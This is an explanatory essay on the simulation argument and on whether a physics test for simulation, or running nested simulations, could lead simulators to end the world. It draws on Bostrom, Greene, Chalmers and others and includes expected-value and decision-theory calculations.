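# Could a physics experiment or a large computation end a simulated world?

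## The simulation argument and the ways a simulated world could end

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is a computer simulation made by someone outside it. In 2012, physicists at the University of Washington, led by Martin Savage, proposed looking for evidence of this in high-energy cosmic rays, whose spectrum might show traces of the grid a computer uses to represent simulated space. If a laboratory ran a test of this kind and found nothing unusual, it would learn very little, because a better-made simulation would leave no detectable traces. If the test succeeded, the laboratory would know that a computer runs our world, and everyone else would soon know too. Whoever runs that computer could presumably switch it off, which raises the question of whether the laboratory should count that risk as a reason not to run the test.

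Philosophers disagree about whether it is dangerous to test if we live in a simulation. Preston Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that such a test may do more expected harm than good, because simulators who study history would have little use for a world whose inhabitants had discovered they were simulated. Others think testing is safe, or that nobody can estimate the risk. A similar dispute is about whether a large enough calculation, especially a simulation of our own, could strain the machine that runs the world. Both disputes go back to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

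### Bostrom's argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that a civilization with vastly more computing power than ours might run ancestor simulations, which are simulations of its own past detailed enough to contain conscious people. He called a civilization "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical law and its supplies of matter and energy allow. He argued that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilizations like ours die out or stall before they become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor simulations in any number, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

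The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilizations that take an interest in ancestor simulations and can afford them, and N the average number that an interested civilization runs. Each simulation repeats the population of one original history. For every original history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N simulated ones, and the fraction of all people who live in simulations is

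f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Bostrom took N to be enormous because, by his estimate, a single planet-sized computer could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a second using only part of its capacity. For example, if one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilization runs a billion, the product is 1,000, and 1,000 of every 1,001 people live in simulations. The fraction of people who are simulated stays low only if f_P or f_I is extremely close to zero. The formula ignores the possibility that civilizations that never run simulations have far larger populations than those that do, a mistake that Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported and repaired in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*. The conclusion still holds if the difference in population is not astronomically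 large.

We need two assumptions to get from this count to a belief about ourselves. One is that minds can run on computers, which philosophers call substrate-independence. Bostrom needed to assume only that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. He took this as given but acknowledged that some people dispute it. If it is false, the people in an ancestor simulation feel nothing, and anyone who does feel something can conclude that she is not one of them.

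The other assumption is a principle of indifference. If a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about which kind of person you are, then your credence (your degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that you live in one should be x. Bostrom compared this to a stretch of junk DNA that a known percentage of the population carries without any outward sign. Before you take a gene test, your credence that you carry it should equal that percentage, however much you differ from the people who carry it. The principle applies only when you don't know which person you are. It does not require dividing belief equally among rival theories of the world, a practice that has given indifference principles a bad reputation.

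The argument does not claim that we are simulated. Someone who expects civilizations to destroy themselves can accept every step and still reject the simulation hypothesis. So can someone who expects posthumans to lose interest, although Bostrom pointed out that this would require practically no civilization to contain even a few rich individuals who wanted to run such simulations and were free to do so. In 2003 he suggested dividing credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which puts the simulation hypothesis near one third. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a figure of his from 2005 on the order of 20 per cent. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) assigned the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declined to give a number. He also remarked that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which alternative is true, but disagree about which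 one it is. Jonathan Birch is among the critics who accept less, and he finds no good reason to believe the argument's conclusion.

### How simulators could save effort and repair mistakes

How an experiment would affect a simulated world depends partly on how the simulation was built. Bostrom conceded that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level is infeasible unless somebody discovers radically new physics. He also thought it unnecessary, because a simulation only has to keep its inhabitants from noticing irregularities. The simulators can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and reduce distant galaxies to the few properties that telescopes detect. They may need to simulate ordinary objects in inhabited places continuously, but they can fill in the microscopic detail when somebody looks. An electron microscope's image has to be plausible, but its user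 can rarely check it against the rest of the microscopic world.

There are exceptions, and Bostrom's main example is the computer. People build computers precisely so that unobserved microscopic events will produce results that they can verify independently. A simulation that sketched the inside of a computer would soon get its sums wrong, so the simulators may have to represent each machine continuously, down to its individual logic elements. The exception is why large computations inside the world come into the question at all: they are among the things simulators cannot easily fake on the cheap. (Bostrom thought the computers of 2003 negligible by posthuman standards.)

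To fill in detail only when it is needed, simulators must know in advance who is about to look. Bostrom supposed that posthuman simulators could track the beliefs in every human brain at all times and so predict when someone was about to make an observation. If people still noticed a flaw, the simulators could edit those people's brains, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation to avoid the problem. In the FAQ, he compares filling in detail on demand to video games that create scenery as the player approaches it, and imagines superintelligent programs that invent details and fix inconsistencies while the simulation runs.

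A detector in a simulated world could show a clear anomaly one day, and by the next the physicists might remember a null result and their data files might show one too. Nobody inside the simulation could distinguish this from a test that had found nothing.

### Revelation, overload and fault

An alteration is a change the simulators make to the simulation while the world goes on, such as erasing Tuesday's result. Termination is the end of the simulation, whether the simulators choose it or their machine fails. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about risk is about which one a given act would cause. An act inside a simulated world could lead to either one in at least three ways.

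A laboratory experiment could end a simulated world through revelation, by showing the inhabitants that they are simulated. Greene argues that the simulators may be running the world to find out how an unsimulated civilization would have behaved, and that people who know they are simulated will stop behaving like one. The simulators could then terminate the simulation to free the machine for a more useful run, or alter it to restore the ignorance on which their research depends. Altering it looks easy while only the people in one building know the result. It becomes a larger job once billions of people have heard and begun to act on the news, though simulators who keep saved copies of earlier states could still restore one from before the test.

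An act could also end a simulated world by overloading the computer that runs it, even if no one inside suspects they are simulated. Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003 when he considered simulated people who run simulations of their own. The computer in base reality, the world that is not itself simulated, must ultimately perform all of their calculations. Even one simulated posthuman civilization might require too much computing power, and in that case, he wrote, we should expect our simulation to be terminated when we are about to become posthuman. Ordinarily we might hope that we are simulated, since that makes it less likely that nearly all civilizations like ours die out before becoming posthuman. But if simulators routinely end simulations at that point, it would be better to hope that posthumans have no interest in ancestor simulations.

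Simulators could respond to overload in milder ways. Bostrom now mentions that they could prevent a civilization from using excessive computing power. They could also end the civilization without necessarily ending the individuals in it, whom they might presumably keep running elsewhere. Greene gives two examples of prevention: changing the simulated laws of physics so that the computers causing the overload do not work, or changing people's psychology so that they no longer want to build them. He doubts that a researcher would choose either, because the researcher could no longer use such a heavily altered history to answer the original question.

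A fault differs from both in that nobody has to make a decision. In Greene's example, a computer simulates a world containing that same computer, which is simulating the same world, and so on without end, so the program never finishes. Present-day systems commonly kill a program automatically when it hangs like this. A fault also need not be proportionate to its cause. A huge calculation might run without trouble, while a small experiment might expose two contradictory pieces of improvised detail and make the program fail. That example is speculative, but programmers will recognize the pattern.

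Faults can also lead to alteration, if the simulators patch the error or restart from a saved state. Greene observes that programmers today generally find it simpler and safer to stop and restart a program than to have it modify itself. A restart is hard to classify because its effect depends on how far back it goes. The world might lose only a few seconds, but if the simulation restarts from the beginning, everyone then alive is gone, even if the new run eventually produces people much like them.

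A cosmic-ray detector adds little to the workload of the computer running the simulation, so any danger it poses comes mainly from revealing that the world is simulated. A giant computation might instead overload that computer or trigger a fault, and keeping the results secret would not reduce that risk.

### Shutdown on Bostrom's list of existential risks

Simulation shutdown entered the literature on catastrophic risk while the simulation argument was still circulating as a draft. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed the threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Among the sudden disasters, he ranked shutdown third, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear holocaust and above badly programmed superintelligence. He tried to order the list roughly by probability, as a starting point for discussion, but gave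 no separate figure for shutdown. The paper's best-known estimate, that it would be misguided to put the probability below 25 per cent, covers existential disasters of every kind.

The third-place ranking is weak evidence about the danger of the laboratory's test, because it is one author's rough ordering and covers shutdown from any cause. Bostrom wrote that either our own actions or outside factors might prompt the decision to shut down a simulation. He later named shutdown as one of the few significant risks that do not arise from human activity, though he excepted some versions of the hypothesis. Simulators could lose interest or funding whatever physicists were doing. The laboratory needs to know how much its test would add to the risk that exists without it.

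Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but in the same paper Bostrom counts it as a real existential risk at the time, because people have to act on the probabilities available to them. By the same standard, the laboratory cannot dismiss the danger merely because the world may turn out not to be simulated. It has to multiply three uncertain quantities: the credence that the world is simulated, the chance that the test would then reveal it, and the chance that the simulators would respond by ending the simulation rather than altering it or ignoring the result. If the credence is one third and, purely for illustration, each of the other two is one in a thousand, the risk is one in three million. Bostrom's argument bears only on the credence, and the other two numbers could easily be wrong by many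 orders of magnitude in either direction.

### What would be lost

The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability, and it may depend on whether a simulated world is real or an illusion. *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2003), argues that it is real. If we discovered that we live in a simulation, we would learn that computation underlies physics and that somebody created our world, but we would still be right to believe that tables exist. Quantum mechanics changed people's ideas of what tables are made of without showing that there are none, and Chalmers thinks the discovery that they are made of bits would do the same. On his view, the word "hand", as we have always used it, would refer to something made of bits, and we would be right to say that we have two hands.

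Chalmers answers the objection that simulating a thing does not produce the thing. He argues that real physical processes may rest on a deeper layer of computation. If they do, it doesn't matter how that layer is implemented or whether someone built it as a simulation, so long as it has the right structure and connects to our experiences in the right way. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with less argument. He sees nothing to be gained by calling a simulated world not "really real", and says only that it would be one part of a larger reality.

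Shutdown would have different effects in Chalmers's original case and in Bostrom's. Chalmers was discussing the film *The Matrix*, where minds sit outside the simulation and receive their experiences from it. Switching off that computer would destroy the simulated cities and bodies, but the minds might survive. In Bostrom's ancestor simulation, the minds are part of the program and stop when it stops, unless the simulators save them. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers holds that life in a simulation can be roughly as good as life in an unsimulated world. He was not writing about shutdown there, but if he is right, ending a populated simulation would cut short billions of lives about as valuable as ordinary human lives.

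Altering a simulated world would do less harm than ending it, but it would still do some. Chalmers allows that people in a simulation that began recently would have false beliefs about the past but mostly true ones about their present surroundings. Physicists whose memories had been edited would be in a similar position on a smaller scale, since they would be right about the detector in front of them but wrong about what it had shown earlier. If the simulators instead rewound the world, everyone's memories would be accurate, but whatever people had done and felt during the discarded period would have left no trace.

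## The case against testing whether the world is simulated

Greene's argument against testing starts with why anyone would simulate our world. Historians cannot rerun 1914 to find out whether the First World War would have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. With a simulation that obeyed the laws of nature and let them change the starting conditions, they could rerun it as often as they wanted. Greene calls a simulation used to answer "what if" questions about the simulators' own past a counterfactual historical simulation. He reasons that if we are simulated, our simulation must concern the past, because nobody in our world has yet invented the technology that runs it.

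### Why researchers would need so many worlds

Researchers can learn very little from a single run. If war fails to break out in one simulated 1914, the reason may be the changed starting conditions or chance. To tell which, they would have to run the period a vast number of times, with small variations, and look for trends. Someone who only wants to experience the war needs one run, or a handful. Greene notes that people today use simulations for both research and entertainment, and he cautiously concludes that we are at least no more likely to be in an entertainment simulation than in a research one.

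The economist Robin Hanson (2001) made the opposite guess in *How To Live In A Simulation*. He expected some historical simulations to serve scholarship but thought that perhaps the vast majority would be made for stories and amusement. In his example, a future customer asks to play a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. Either kind of simulation could be more common. The runs of one million-run study would outnumber a thousand such parties, but if a billion customers each ordered a party, the parties would outnumber the runs of a hundred such studies by ten to one.

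Bostrom's argument depends on the number of simulated people, however, which supports Greene's position. Hanson's simulated party might contain only the guests in one building for one night, while a simulation of world history contains billions of people. A randomly chosen simulated person would then probably be in a research simulation, unless simulations made for entertainment also include whole worlds.

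### How a discovery would spoil the data

Suppose the simulators want to know how world wars affect the development of political systems, which is Greene's example. They end a war a year early and follow the consequences for a century. Partway through, a laboratory announces that the world is a simulation, and people believe it. If the news changes the course of history, every later election and treaty reflects both the news and the shortened war, and the simulators cannot easily separate the two effects.

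Greene (2019), in the New York Times article *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, compared learning whether the world is simulated to unblinding a drug trial. Patients must not know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, and if they find out, the researchers have to cancel the trial.

The argument still needs a reason why the simulators would end the world rather than repair it. Greene doubts that a heavily altered history would still be useful to researchers, a concern he calls the relevance problem. This concern is most convincing for large changes, such as new physical laws. Deleting one laboratory's result is a much smaller change, and the relevance problem alone does not show that simulators would avoid it. The number of runs supports the argument better. Simulators with a million versions of the same century would lose almost nothing by discarding one, so they would have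 little reason to try to save it.

This is a guess about the habits of people we know nothing about, and Greene presents it as one. He concedes that advanced programmers may not share our preference for stopping a faulty program, and he describes termination as one possibility among many. He also grants that some simulators may want to know what happens when people find out that they are simulated. Ending such a simulation at the moment of discovery would waste the data it was made to produce. Greene's critics emphasize this exception.

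### Why argument would be harmless and experiment would not

Bostrom's 2003 paper has persuaded many people that they may well be simulated, but Greene thinks it is safe even if simulators end worlds whose inhabitants learn the truth. Philosophers in base reality would have the same evidence about computers and reason the same way, so they would write the same papers and persuade the same readers. A simulated world in which philosophy has convinced millions of people therefore still matches the history it is supposed to represent. A positive test result is different, because nobody in base reality would observe one.

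The drug trial fits this distinction well. Patients normally know from the start that they might be getting the placebo. This does no harm, because everyone in the trial knows the same thing, but it does harm the trial if a patient learns which pill she has.

Bostrom accepts Greene's distinction and describes philosophical methods as immune to the worry. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, also conclude that undeniable glitches could end a simulation but philosophical speculation could not. The danger is also narrower than it first appears, because only a positive result would make the simulated history depart from the real one. Physicists in base reality can build the same detector, run it and find nothing, so neither running the test nor getting a negative result is a departure. A positive result can happen only in a simulation with a flaw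 the detector can find.

Hanson had suggested something similar in 2001. If simulations tend to end when enough of the people in them become confident that they are simulated, he wrote, then anyone who wants to live long might want to prevent that. But he added that the simulators' real ancestors presumably included many people who thought they were probably simulated, so a similar number in a simulated world should do no harm. Too few might even be a problem, because that would also depart from the historical record.

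Hanson and Greene both compare the simulated world with the real one, but Hanson counts how many people believe they are simulated, whatever convinced them, while Greene is concerned with beliefs that rest on evidence available only inside a simulation. On Hanson's version, discouraging people from discussing the idea could be risky. Hanson offered no argument that simulations do end in this way. His paper is mostly about how to keep simulators interested, and it recommends being entertaining and staying close to famous people. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them.

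### Boring and shocking results

Greene compares testing the simulation hypothesis to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If you pull the trigger once and the gun does not fire, you have weak evidence that it is empty, which Greene calls the boring result. If it fires, the shot proves that the gun was loaded but kills you, which he calls the shocking result. Since the shocking result is worth less than nothing to you, you would have reason to play only if you valued the boring result enormously.

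A negative result from a simulation test is even less informative than the click of a revolver on an empty chamber. If you think a six-chamber revolver is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet, a single click lowers your credence that it is loaded from 50 per cent to about 45. Suppose, for illustration, that your credence that the world is simulated is one third, and that a cosmic-ray test would have one chance in a thousand of exposing a simulation. A negative result would lower your credence from 33.33 per cent to 33.31.

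Better detectors would help only up to a point, because a simulation could have been programmed to show us whatever we observe. To show that the world is not simulated, physicists would have to find a pattern of observations that no computer could have produced, and Greene points out that they have not claimed to have one.

Greene argues that a positive result would settle whether the world is simulated, even if the observation is an illusion. If the anomaly is a real feature of our world, it shows that a computer runs the world. If the simulators' program only made it appear on our instruments, we are still simulated, because that program exists. This reasoning applies only after physicists have ruled out ordinary explanations, such as a faulty instrument or a natural process that nobody yet understands.

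So for anyone who wants to know whether the world is simulated, nearly all the value of a test must come from the shocking result. In the roulette case, the gun kills you instantly, without anyone having to decide anything, but in the simulation case someone has to respond to the discovery by ending the world. The comparison shows why the boring result cannot justify the test, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the simulators are to respond that way.

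### How much risk an experiment may carry

Greene relies on what he calls the scientific-conduct premise, that it is irrational to run an experiment unless the chance that it would destroy us is exceedingly small. He thinks scientists already accept this, and he cites the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, as evidence. Before it opened, members of the public worried that its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. A CERN safety group studied the dangers and concluded in 2003 that the collisions posed no threat.

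Greene asks what would have happened if the group had instead found a 1 per cent chance of disaster, or even 0.001 per cent (one in 100,000). He thinks the physicists could have continued only if the expected rewards were extreme and they had shown that no safer research would bring similar benefits. He then imagines a proposal for a new collider experiment that would very probably find nothing of interest but, if it succeeded, would reveal a shocking truth about the universe and might annihilate it. He argues that nobody would approve this experiment, and that testing whether the world is simulated has the same balance of risk and reward. He suspects that people judge simulation tests more leniently because they sound like science fiction. Researchers who propose such tests cannot use that excuse, since they take the hypothesis seriously enough to want to test it.

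The rule is hard to dispute when someone can estimate the risk. CERN's physicists could work out from known physics what a collision would do. Nobody can work out what simulators intend in a comparable way, so nobody can show whether a probe's risk is above or below the threshold. Greene treats this uncertainty as a reason for caution, given how much is at stake.

### The expected value of a test

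Greene makes his argument in words, but it is easy to write down. Take the laboratory's three uncertain quantities again: p is the credence that the world is simulated, d the chance that the test would then reveal it, and t the chance that the simulators would respond by ending the world. Let K be the value of knowing that we are simulated, L the loss if the world ends, and B the value of the boring result. If we ignore false alarms, the expected value of the test is

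EV = p × d × (K − t × L) + (1 − p × d) × B

The formula slightly favors the test, because it counts the knowledge at full value even if the world ends the next day. If B is close to zero, as Greene holds, the sign of the result depends only on the bracketed term. The test does more expected harm than good whenever t is greater than K/L.

This means that Greene does not need to convince anyone that we are probably simulated. A lower credence makes the expected harm smaller, but it doesn't turn the harm into a benefit. (With a credence of exactly zero the formula gives zero, but then there would be no point in running the test.)

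The chance t is itself a product of three others: that our world is a historical research simulation whose subject is something other than discovery, that the news would change history enough to spoil the data, and that the simulators would then end the run. Suppose these chances are one half, one half and one tenth, so that t is 1/40. Suppose also that p is one third, d is one in a thousand, and losing the world would be a million times as bad as the knowledge is good. All of these numbers are invented. The expected value is then

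EV = (1/3,000) × (K − 25,000 K) ≈ −8.3 K

On these figures, the expected harm from running the test is about eight times the value of the discovery. The test has a one in 120,000 chance of ending the world, close to the 0.001 per cent risk that Greene thinks would have stopped the collider. With eight billion people alive, that is about 67,000 expected deaths.

If we cut the credence to one in 300, the expected loss shrinks to about 0.08 K but remains a loss. If we restore the credence to one third and cut t to one in ten million, the test becomes barely worth running. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that a discovery would have some real chance of leading the simulators to end the world. Because L is so large, any chance above one in a million makes the test not worth running here. But Greene supports a chance above that level only by analogy with how people use computers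 today.

The credence matters more if the test has other uses. Physicists would learn about cosmic rays from a cosmic-ray survey whatever it showed about simulators, so B may not be zero. With a credence of one in 300, that knowledge would justify the survey if it were worth a twelfth of K.

An anonymous referee questioned the size of L. Perhaps the end of a simulation is less bad than the destruction of base reality, because conscious life would continue outside it, and people very like us might still exist in parallel runs. Greene replies that many cosmologists would say much the same about an unsimulated universe, which probably contains other life and may be infinite, and yet few people find the destruction of the Earth any less terrible for that reason. He also allows that the simulators might reward us for the discovery. A large enough reward, if it were likely enough, would reverse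 the result. Greene knows of nobody who has seriously defended testing on these grounds, and he compares the related hope that simulators would upload us to paradise to speculative theology. (He also rejects the charge that his own argument is a version of Pascal's Wager.)

### The newspaper article and the response

Greene ends his academic paper cautiously, writing that these experiments "may have negative expected value" and asking scientists to consider the risk of termination before running them. His New York Times article of 10 August 2019 is much more forceful. He warned there that testing could be "a catastrophically bad idea" and wrote that the results would be either extremely uninteresting or spectacularly dangerous. "Spectacularly" goes beyond what his argument supports, because he shows that a positive result might be dangerous but doesn't estimate how likely the danger is.

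He also wrote that nobody had run any of the proposed experiments yet and that he hoped nobody ever would. Turchin and colleagues, writing in the same year, thought two such tests had already been done. One measured how often radiation flips bits in a computer's memory. If the radiation came from the simulators' own world, moving the computer should make no difference, but the error rate fell when the experimenters put the computer in a shielded underground bunker, which was a boring result in Greene's terms.

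Eleven days after the article appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander replied with *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) on Slate Star Codex. He argued that simulators who could notice our discovery would also have noticed the plans for the experiment, just published in a national newspaper, and could fake the result. Several of his readers thought the question was not worth asking. One compared it to refusing to investigate whether quarks are made of tiny green pixies, in case the pixies take offence and leave. Another had run hundreds of thousands of simulations as a graduate student and scrapped most of them. He doubted that a simulator in the same position would watch closely enough to notice what our physicists were doing.

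Bostrom has since come to largely agree with Greene. He thinks that if an experiment could give clear evidence one way or the other, we should probably not run it. However, he doubts that anyone could design one, because the simulators could fake the results. He is even more critical of attempts to "hack the simulation". He compares them to trying to set off a nuclear explosion by smashing two rocks together, which would be foolish because it could not work, and even more foolish if it could.

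## The case against running simulations of our own

People in a simulated world might also endanger it by running their own simulations, even if they learned nothing about their own world by doing so. Bostrom saw no barrier in principle to such nested simulations, since programmers already run simulated computers inside other simulated computers. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* numbers the layers, with base reality as level 0, a simulation run from there as level 1, a simulation run by the people at level 1 as level 2, and so on.

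### Why nesting could cost so much

The computer in base reality must ultimately perform every nested calculation. Bostrom estimated that simulating one history like ours would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, most of them to simulate brains. A planet-sized computer that could perform 10^42 operations a second would need at most a millionth of a second.

But suppose the simulated people build their own planet-sized computer and use it to run ancestor simulations. If the machine in base reality has to reproduce every operation, simulating one second of that computer's work takes at least a million times as much computation as simulating all the history before it. The people in those new simulations, at level 2, may then want planet-sized computers too. If every world ran 1,000 simulations, there would be 1,000 worlds at level 1, a million at level 2 and a billion at level 3, and the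 number would keep growing until something stopped it.

Bostrom suggested in 2003 that simulators might end a world when its people are about to become posthuman, because of the computing power that nested simulations would require. Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, argued that we are very probably in a historical simulation and that the simulators would want to avoid nesting, which he called "stacking". They would therefore probably end each run when simulation technology first became widely available, which he estimated as 2050. He concluded that planning beyond that date is futile. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, calls this reasoning highly speculative, but he agrees that living in a simulation could bring special risks and that people might reduce them by restricting technology.

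Whether restraint would help depends on what triggers the shutdown. Greene's argument is about simulators who stop a run only when its people start simulations of their own, in which case those people can stay safe by never doing so. If the simulators instead stop every run in 2050, it makes no difference what anyone inside decides.

### Two problems for the simulators

The first is the hanging problem, Greene's name for the endless loop that results when a computer simulates itself. Leaving out unimportant detail does not prevent this if every simulated computer still simulates another. Even without an endless loop, nested simulations could use so much computing capacity that the simulators could no longer run many histories side by side, as researchers would want to.

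Adopting a rule against nested simulations would give us reason to worry about our own world, even though the rule looks like a sensible precaution. Greene points out that if we programmed our ancestor simulations to stop before their inhabitants ran simulations of their own, we would have evidence that our simulators, if we have any, had done the same. If we allowed three layers instead, we would have to wonder whether we were already in the third.

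Instead of ending a simulation, simulators could change the laws of physics so that nested simulations fail. But this raises what Greene sees as a relevance problem, because he doubts that a history altered that much would be useful to researchers. He thinks the problem is particularly serious if the researchers are studying what human beings believe and do.

An easier fix seems possible, however. Bostrom thought that simulators must represent computers in full because people can check a computer's results. But nobody at level 1 can check a simulation's account of how 1914 would have turned out if the Archduke had lived, so the simulators could give historians there plausible findings without running level 2. Those historians might then write somewhat different books from their counterparts in base reality, but this is a much smaller change than new laws of physics. Greene's argument works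 only if the simulators would rather end a world than fake its research.

### Margaret's program

To work out what people in this position should do, Greene imagines a computer scientist called Margaret. She has written a program that will simulate her own past life millions of times, with different starting conditions and chance events. Each run takes a few seconds, and the Margaret inside it cannot tell it from base reality. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to run simulations of her own. If she decides against it, she lives out a natural lifespan. Margaret would love to see the results, but she may be one of the simulated Margarets, in which case running the program will kill her.

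Greene assigns a value of 1 to running the program in base reality, −1 to running it inside a simulation, and 0 to not running it, whether or not we are in a simulation. These values treat the benefit of the results as equal in size to the harm of death. He made them unrealistically favorable to the program so that the argument would not depend on high stakes.

Philosophers disagree about how to use such figures when a choice is also evidence about the chooser's situation. Under evidential decision theory, Margaret should judge an act by how things probably are, given that she performs it. The expected value of an act A is the sum, over every way w the world might be, of the probability of w given A multiplied by the value of w:

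EU(A) = Σ p(w | A) × u(w)

Suppose the program makes a million copies of Margaret, and all of them decide as she does because they have the same reasons. If she runs it, she is one of 1,000,001 Margarets who do so, and only one of them is in base reality. The expected value of running it is then

EU(run) = (1/1,000,001) × 1 + (1,000,000/1,000,001) × (−1) ≈ −0.999998

Refraining is worth 0, so Margaret should refrain. Greene gives no figure and says only that the value of running the program is negative if the choices are correlated. The choices don't have to match perfectly. Many copies might lead different lives and never write the program, or might write it and decide not to run it. If only one copy in a thousand ran it, a Margaret who ran it would still be one of 1,001, and the value would be about −0.998. Running the program breaks even only if exactly one of the million copies makes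 the same choice as the original.

Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about. Running the program cannot put Margaret inside a simulation, because she either is in one already or is not. What matters is her credence c, at the moment of choice, that running the program would end her life. The expected value is

EU(run) = (1 − c) × 1 + c × (−1) = 1 − 2c

This is positive if c is below 0.5 and negative if c is above it. To find c, Margaret can start from the fact that somebody in base reality has finished the program. If she is in base reality, she finished it herself, and if she is simulated, the original Margaret must have finished it to simulate her. She doesn't know whether the original ran it, but her own inclination is good evidence because they think alike.

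If Margaret is 90 per cent sure that she will run the program, she should be about 90 per cent sure that she is simulated. Running it is then worth 1 − 1.8, or −0.8, which is a reason to refrain. But as she leans toward refraining, she becomes more confident that no simulated Margarets exist and that the program is harmless. Once she is only 10 per cent sure that she will run it, c, her credence that she is simulated, is about 0.1, and running it is worth 1 − 0.2, or +0.8. The calculation therefore gives her a reason to choose whichever option she is leaning against.

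On Greene's reading, causal decision theorists such as Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce would say this instability has no obvious resolution, so their theory recommends neither running the program nor refraining. Greene thinks running it is intuitively irrational. He compares Margaret's situation to a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a man would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths but is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Egan and several others think he plainly should not press it, and they treat the case as evidence against causal decision theory.

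The two theories nearly agree once the stakes are realistic. If death is L times as bad as the results are good, and c is the chance that Margaret is simulated, the expected value of running the program becomes 1 − (1 + L) × c, and the threshold for c falls from 0.5 to 1/(1 + L). With L at a million, running the program looks worthwhile to Margaret only if she puts c below about one in a million. To do that, she must already be almost certain that she will refrain. The instability remains, but it affects only people who have almost decided not to run the program.

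### Refraining as evidence

Greene also asks what Margaret should believe before the program is ready. If she expects not to run it because she fears termination, she can infer that the original Margaret had the same fear and didn't run it either. In that case there are no simulated Margarets, and she is in base reality. If she expects to run it out of curiosity, she should infer that the original was just as curious and that she is probably a simulation. If she expects never to run it, she has little reason to write it.

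By the same reasoning, rational civilizations would not run ancestor simulations, for fear of ending their own worlds. This supports the second alternative in Bostrom's argument, that almost no posthuman civilization runs such simulations. Any civilization that expected to refrain for this reason could conclude that others had too, and that it was therefore probably not simulated. Greene presents this as a previously unnoticed reason to believe that we live in base reality.

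Turchin and colleagues object that the fear of overloading the simulators' computer presupposes that there are simulators, so it can hardly show that there are none. The same instability troubled Margaret, because if everybody refrains from running simulations, nobody was ever in danger. Someone who follows evidential decision theory can accept that, since her reason for refraining is what would probably be true if she did not.

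Their other objection, that at least some civilizations will accept the risk, is harder to answer. In Bostrom's count, simulated people can outnumber unsimulated ones even if only a tiny fraction of civilizations run simulations, as long as each runs a vast number. Restraint by the great majority would therefore not show that we are probably in base reality.

Greene considers a similar worry, that simulation technology might become so easy to use that individuals could decide for themselves whether to run simulations. He replies that the same is true of nuclear weapons and self-replicating nanobots. If civilizations cannot keep dangerous technology away from reckless people, almost all of them will destroy themselves, and few will be left to simulate anybody. The ones that survive will have learned to control such technology, and they could control simulations too.

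The comparison with nanobots, which kill civilizations that use them carelessly, fails in base reality because running simulations there is harmless to the people who do it. Reckless simulators in base reality are therefore not eliminated by their carelessness and may fill their computers with simulated people. The existence of such simulators would undermine Greene's inference.

Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, gives rough odds on whether our own civilization will run simulations of at least tens of thousands of interacting minds, which need not be the simulators' ancestors. If technological progress does not halt in the next century, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that such simulations could contain conscious minds. If they could, he puts the chance that people will deliberately run thousands of them at about 60 per cent, and the chance that humanity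 will universally enforce a ban at about 5 per cent. He also sees a 40 per cent chance that people will run them in large numbers without believing that the minds inside are conscious. These possibilities overlap, and the numbers are one philosopher's guesses. But the last possibility is a difficulty for Greene, because Margaret knows exactly what her program does, while a civilization might not know that its simulations contain conscious minds.

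### From Margaret to us

Margaret knows that her program ends any run in which a copy uses it. We don't know whether our simulators, if we have any, would do the same, and they might permit some nested simulations. Greene accepts that this lowers the risk, but he thinks it would remain significant unless they permitted a very large number, and we could not know their limit. His scientific-conduct premise, that only an exceedingly small chance of destruction is acceptable, would therefore still be a reason not to go ahead.

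A generous limit on nested simulations might help less than it seems to. If every world ran one simulation and the simulators allowed 999 layers, only one world in a thousand would be at the limit. But if every world ran 100 simulations, about 99 per cent of all worlds would be in the bottom layer, however many layers there were. Most people about to switch on a simulation would then exceed the limit by doing so.

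We can infer little from our survival so far about where any limit lies, because nobody that we know of has run an ancestor simulation. Saad adds that the apparent absence of other advanced civilizations suggests that few have been in a position to trigger a shutdown. He thinks this should raise our estimate of the risk, since a long record of safe simulations by other civilizations would have been reassuring.

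Margaret also knows that her simulator, if she has one, would be a woman very like herself, whereas Turchin and colleagues think that any simulators of ours are probably aliens. Civilizations anywhere in a large universe could simulate creatures like us, for example to estimate how common other civilizations are. Our decision not to run simulations would then be poor evidence about what the aliens decide. Turchin and colleagues suggest one could still argue that the aliens decide by the same logic as we do, but they expect an infinite universe to contain some risk-takers who run simulations anyway.

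If the simulators were alien, Greene's argument would lose its reassuring part, but its warning would still apply. Suppose Margaret thought there was a 90 per cent chance that strangers were simulating her, and that they would end the simulation if she ran her program. Her credence would stay at 90 per cent whether or not she was inclined to run it, the instability would disappear, and even causal decision theory would imply that she should not run it. Greene makes the same point more generally, arguing that doubts about whether the simulators resemble us cannot give anyone more reason to run simulations.

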